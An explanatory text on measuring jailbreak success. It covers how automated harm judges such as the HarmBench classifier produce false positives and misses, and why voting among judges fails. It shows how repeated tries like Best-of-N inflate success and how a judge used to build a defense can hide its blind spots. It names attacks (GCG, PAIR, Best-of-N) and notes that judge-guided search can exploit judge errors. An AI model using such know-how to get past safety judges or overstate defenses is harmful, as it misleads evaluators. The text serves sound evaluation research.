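The HarmBench classifier's false positive rate varies with the answers it judges. It was 16% on the answers in Gao's study and 26.8% on the JailbreakBench set, where the classifier also missed 12.7% of the harmful answers. Chao and colleagues attribute many of the false positives to 100 harmless examples that they chose for their resemblance to harmful ones.

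The choice between these two sets of error rates hardly matters when attacks usually succeed. A reported ASR of 57% becomes 50% with the first set and 49% with the second. But a reported ASR of 20% becomes 5% with the first set and −11% with the second, which is impossible. Corrections borrowed from another dataset are therefore least reliable at low ASRs, the range that most claims about defenses concern.

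Even the 16% false positive rate can't apply to every model, because the classifier would then give an ASR of 16% for a model that refused every request. Plain refusals are easy to recognize, so the rate on them is presumably far lower. The false positives come mostly from answers that are neither refusals nor real help, and a defense can change how many of those answers a model gives.

Several defenses change the model's answers a lot. Circuit Breakers can produce garbled text, and EASE adds written reasoning before a refusal. A judge's error rates on the undefended model's answers may therefore not hold for either defense.

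### Four judges on hard cases

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger check of judges on answers to real attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They attacked four models on 100 behaviors from HarmBench: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen-3-32B. The attacks were direct requests, GCG, a version of GCG that uses a judge's feedback, PAIR, and Best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered copies of a request and keeps the most harmful answer.

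People rated 6,642 of the answers on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. An answer could count as harmful even if its instructions would not have worked. The researchers compared these ratings with the verdicts of four judges: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge.

One comparison used balanced data, in which half the answers from each model and attack were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On answers to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Overall, answers from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge.

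A different cutoff would not have helped much. JailJudge scores each answer, and on Llama-3.1-8B a harmful answer had a 48% to 64% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one, depending on the attack.

These figures seem to conflict with the 90% accuracy that Gao measured for the HarmBench classifier because the two studies used very different answers. Schwinn and colleagues had people label only answers that another judge, a trained version of StrongREJECT, had scored as harmful. That removed nearly all the obvious refusals, which any judge gets right, and kept the harmless answers that StrongREJECT had wrongly scored as harmful. The results show that judges do badly on hard cases, but they aren't evidence that an ordinary ASR is as unreliable as a coin flip.

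The selection also means that nobody read the answers StrongREJECT scored as safe, so these data can't be used to estimate how much harm it missed. Its recall is unknown, and so is its false positive rate, which depends on how many harmless answers it scored correctly. The correction that uses these two rates therefore can't be applied to StrongREJECT.

Probably only about 22% of the answers that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful, but this estimate depends on correcting an error in the paper. Schwinn and colleagues give 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. Since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642, either the percentages or the counts must be swapped. The counts are probably right, because the paper also says that the number of answers falls with each step up the scale of harm. The sample gives some attacks more weight than others, so StrongREJECT's precision would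 differ in a test with a different mix of attacks.

The researchers corrected the attacks' success rates by multiplying them by precision. In the comparison they highlight, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. This correction is more defensible here than in the worked example above, because the precision comes from the same experiment rather than from a dataset with a different share of harm. The corrected rates could still be too low, because they leave out any harm that StrongREJECT missed.

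### Why a second judge may not help

Adding more judges and taking a vote may not catch one judge's mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found that agreement among their four judges was a poor guide to whether they were right. On several behaviors, the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. When three judges all got an answer wrong, the fourth usually did too.

One would expect this if the judges learned from similar data and respond to the same surface features. It also limits what a reader can conclude when a paper reports similar ASRs from two automated judges.

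Schwinn and colleagues offer a set of 41 behaviors on which judges are more accurate, averaging about 70%. Using only these behaviors reduces judging errors but also changes what the test measures. Judges are probably more accurate on blatant harms than on subtle ones such as propaganda, and a defense that stops the blatant ones may not stop the others.

### False positives over many tries

Because an ASR per behavior needs only one success in many tries, a single false positive is enough to mark a behavior as broken. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability f, the earlier formula for independent tries gives the chance of at least one false success in k tries:

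1 − (1 − f)^k

At f = 2% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, so the attacker would appear to break most behaviors on a model that never gave a harmful answer.

| False positive rate | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 16% | 16% | 83% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A false positive rate of 2% is realistic for a good judge. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 2.3% for a combination of three automated judges, measured on 600 human-labeled answers. To keep the chance of a false success below 5% over 100 tries, a judge would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. For 500 tries, it would need about one in 10,000.

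A judge tends to be wrong about particular kinds of answer, so its false positives are concentrated on some behaviors. This usually makes the problem smaller than the table suggests, because the table assumes independent errors. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated each direct request 100 times, their judge flagged at least one answer for only half of the requests. At an independent false positive rate of 2%, it would have done so for about 87% of them even if every answer had been harmless, so its false positive rate on those answers must have been much lower.

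False positives from the judge are a particular risk for Best-of-N, which can make up to 10,000 tries per behavior. The more tries an attack makes, the more of its counted successes may be false positives. If ASR keeps rising with the query budget, the attacker may still be finding weaknesses, or false positives may still be accumulating.

Some attacks search for the judge's false positives. The version of GCG that Schwinn and colleagues tested uses a judge's scores to decide which prompts to keep, so it can drift toward answers that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. Some of its success against Circuit Breakers could therefore be judge error, but other attacks reached 100% success rates, so the defense was probably unsound.

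On a test of ordinary size, a person can read each answer the judge flags as a success before the search stops, and let the search continue if the answer is harmless. With 100 behaviors and a modest false positive rate, this takes a few hours and removes nearly all the inflation. If nobody can read the answers, Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged answers per behavior. With a precision of 22% and independent errors, it would take 13 flagged answers to be 95% sure that at least one was harmful, and more if the errors were correlated.

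### When one judge both shapes and scores a defense

The judge can also become part of the defense. Shi and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B at three points in their work on EASE:

1. They kept a larger model's training answers only if the guard scored them as safe.
2. They chose jailbreak prompts for training only if the guard scored the original small model's answers as harmful.
3. They used the guard to measure the ASR before and after training.

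The guard also scored the experiment that compared larger models as teachers. That experiment used 250 prompts from the WildJailbreak test set, so the test set had a small influence on the design of the defense.

Suppose the guard scores some type of harmful answer as safe. In the first step, answers of that type stay in the training data as examples of good behavior. In the second, prompts that draw such answers from the small model never enter the training set, so training doesn't directly address them. In the third, the final test counts the same answers as safe, so it doesn't reveal what the first two steps missed.

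In an invented example, 50% of jailbreak prompts get a harmful answer before training. The guard detects four-fifths of these answers, so it reports an ASR of 40%. Training then removes most of the harmful answers that the guard detects, but none of those it misses.

| Invented results | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers that the guard recognizes | 40% | 5% |
| Harmful answers that it misses | 10% | 10% |
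| Reported ASR | 40% | 5% |
| True ASR | 50% | 15% |
| The guard's recall | 80% | 33% |

The defense is useful, but the true ASR is three times the reported one. Dividing the reported 5% by the guard's recall before training, 0.8, gives only about 6%. This correction is too small because training removed the answers that the guard was good at recognizing, which lowered its recall.

Nobody has shown that this happened to EASE. A model that has learned to refuse will refuse many requests whose answers the guard would have missed, so the measured fall in ASR is probably mostly real. But the design doesn't justify confidence in the low ASRs that remain, such as 3% or 5%, because a blind spot in the guard would distort these most. A person could settle this fairly quickly by reading a few hundred answers that the guard scored as safe.

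The problem is common enough that benchmark designers have made rules against it. Mazeika and colleagues found several papers that scored a method with the same measure it had optimized. They say this can lead to substantial gaming, and recommend a separate judge for the final test. Chao and colleagues bar people who submit attacks or defenses to JailbreakBench from using its official judge in their methods. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which proposes a defense for AI agents, used one judge to build its dataset and another for the final evaluation. Manual checks of a balanced sample of verdicts agreed with the first judge 94% of the time and with the second 98% of the time.

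A different judge is better than the same one, but results from Schwinn and colleagues suggest it may share the blind spot. People should also read some of the answers in the final check.

### Inflated attacks or flattered defenses?

Judge error can inflate an attack's success or flatter a defense, and often one can work out which from the judge's error rates. The formula for the reported ASR gives a break-even point at

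A = f / (f + 1 − s)

A judge overstates the ASR when the true ASR is below the judge's break-even point and understates it when the true ASR is above that point. With Gao's figures, the HarmBench classifier's break-even point is 86%, so it overstates the ASR in almost any realistic test. The Qwen2.5-7B judge's is about 1%, so it understates the ASR unless the model is almost perfectly safe. The three combined judges in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 23.6% of harmful answers, which puts their break-even point near 9%. They would make a very strong defense look slightly worse than it is and a weak one look better.

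Published checks have found that judges can both overcount and undercount successful attacks. In *Defense-as-Skill*, whenever people and the judges disagreed, the judges had wrongly counted a success. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person read 618 answers without seeing the automated labels and marked 494 as harmful, while the automated labels marked 402. The gap would be smaller in a random sample, because the judge had been inconsistent or had given no verdict on many of these answers. Replacing the automated labels with the person's raised the measured ASR by 0 to 6 percentage points, depending on the safeguard.

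The most reliable method needs no error rates from elsewhere. The tester saves every answer, with and without the defense, and sorts each set into answers that the judge flagged and answers that it didn't. People then label a random sample from each of the four piles, without knowing which pile an answer came from. For each condition,

true ASR = (share flagged × share of flagged answers that are harmful) + (share not flagged × share of unflagged answers that are harmful)

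Here is an invented example with one answer per prompt and 100 labels per pile:

| Invented results | Without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 60% | 10% |
| Flagged answers that people call harmful | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Unflagged answers that people call harmful | 5 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Estimated true ASR | 56% | 12% |

The judge overstated the attack success rate (ASR) on the undefended model, reporting 60% where the labels give 56%, and understated it on the defended model, reporting 10% where the labels give 12%. Half of the answers it flagged on the defended model were false alarms, yet the reported ASR was still too low, because there were nine times as many unflagged answers and the harmful ones among them outnumbered the false alarms.

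The unflagged answers also contribute most of the uncertainty. With 8 harmful answers in a sample of 100, the true share could be from about 4% to 15%, and that range alone puts the ASR with the defense between roughly 9% and 18%. A tester who can label more answers should therefore choose them from this group. Many researchers check only the flagged answers, which can reveal an overstated ASR but can't reveal harmful answers the judge missed, which make a defense look better than it is.

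Labeling each condition separately matters because an error that is the same in both may not affect the comparison, while one that differs can create or hide an effect. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) made this check on 250 answers from four versions of an attack on models that read images. The judge agreed with the human labels only 80% of the time, and using the human labels instead changed the ASR by −3 to +7 percentage points. The main rankings of the four versions stayed the same, so the paper's conclusions did not depend on the judge.

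Readers who have only the published paper can still check how it judged answers. Its attack success rates are probably too high if it used refusal-phrase matching, or if it allowed hundreds of tries and counted any flagged answer as a success without anyone reading it. If the judge was a small prompted chat model, or was also used to train or filter the defense, a low rate may partly reflect harmful answers that the judge missed.
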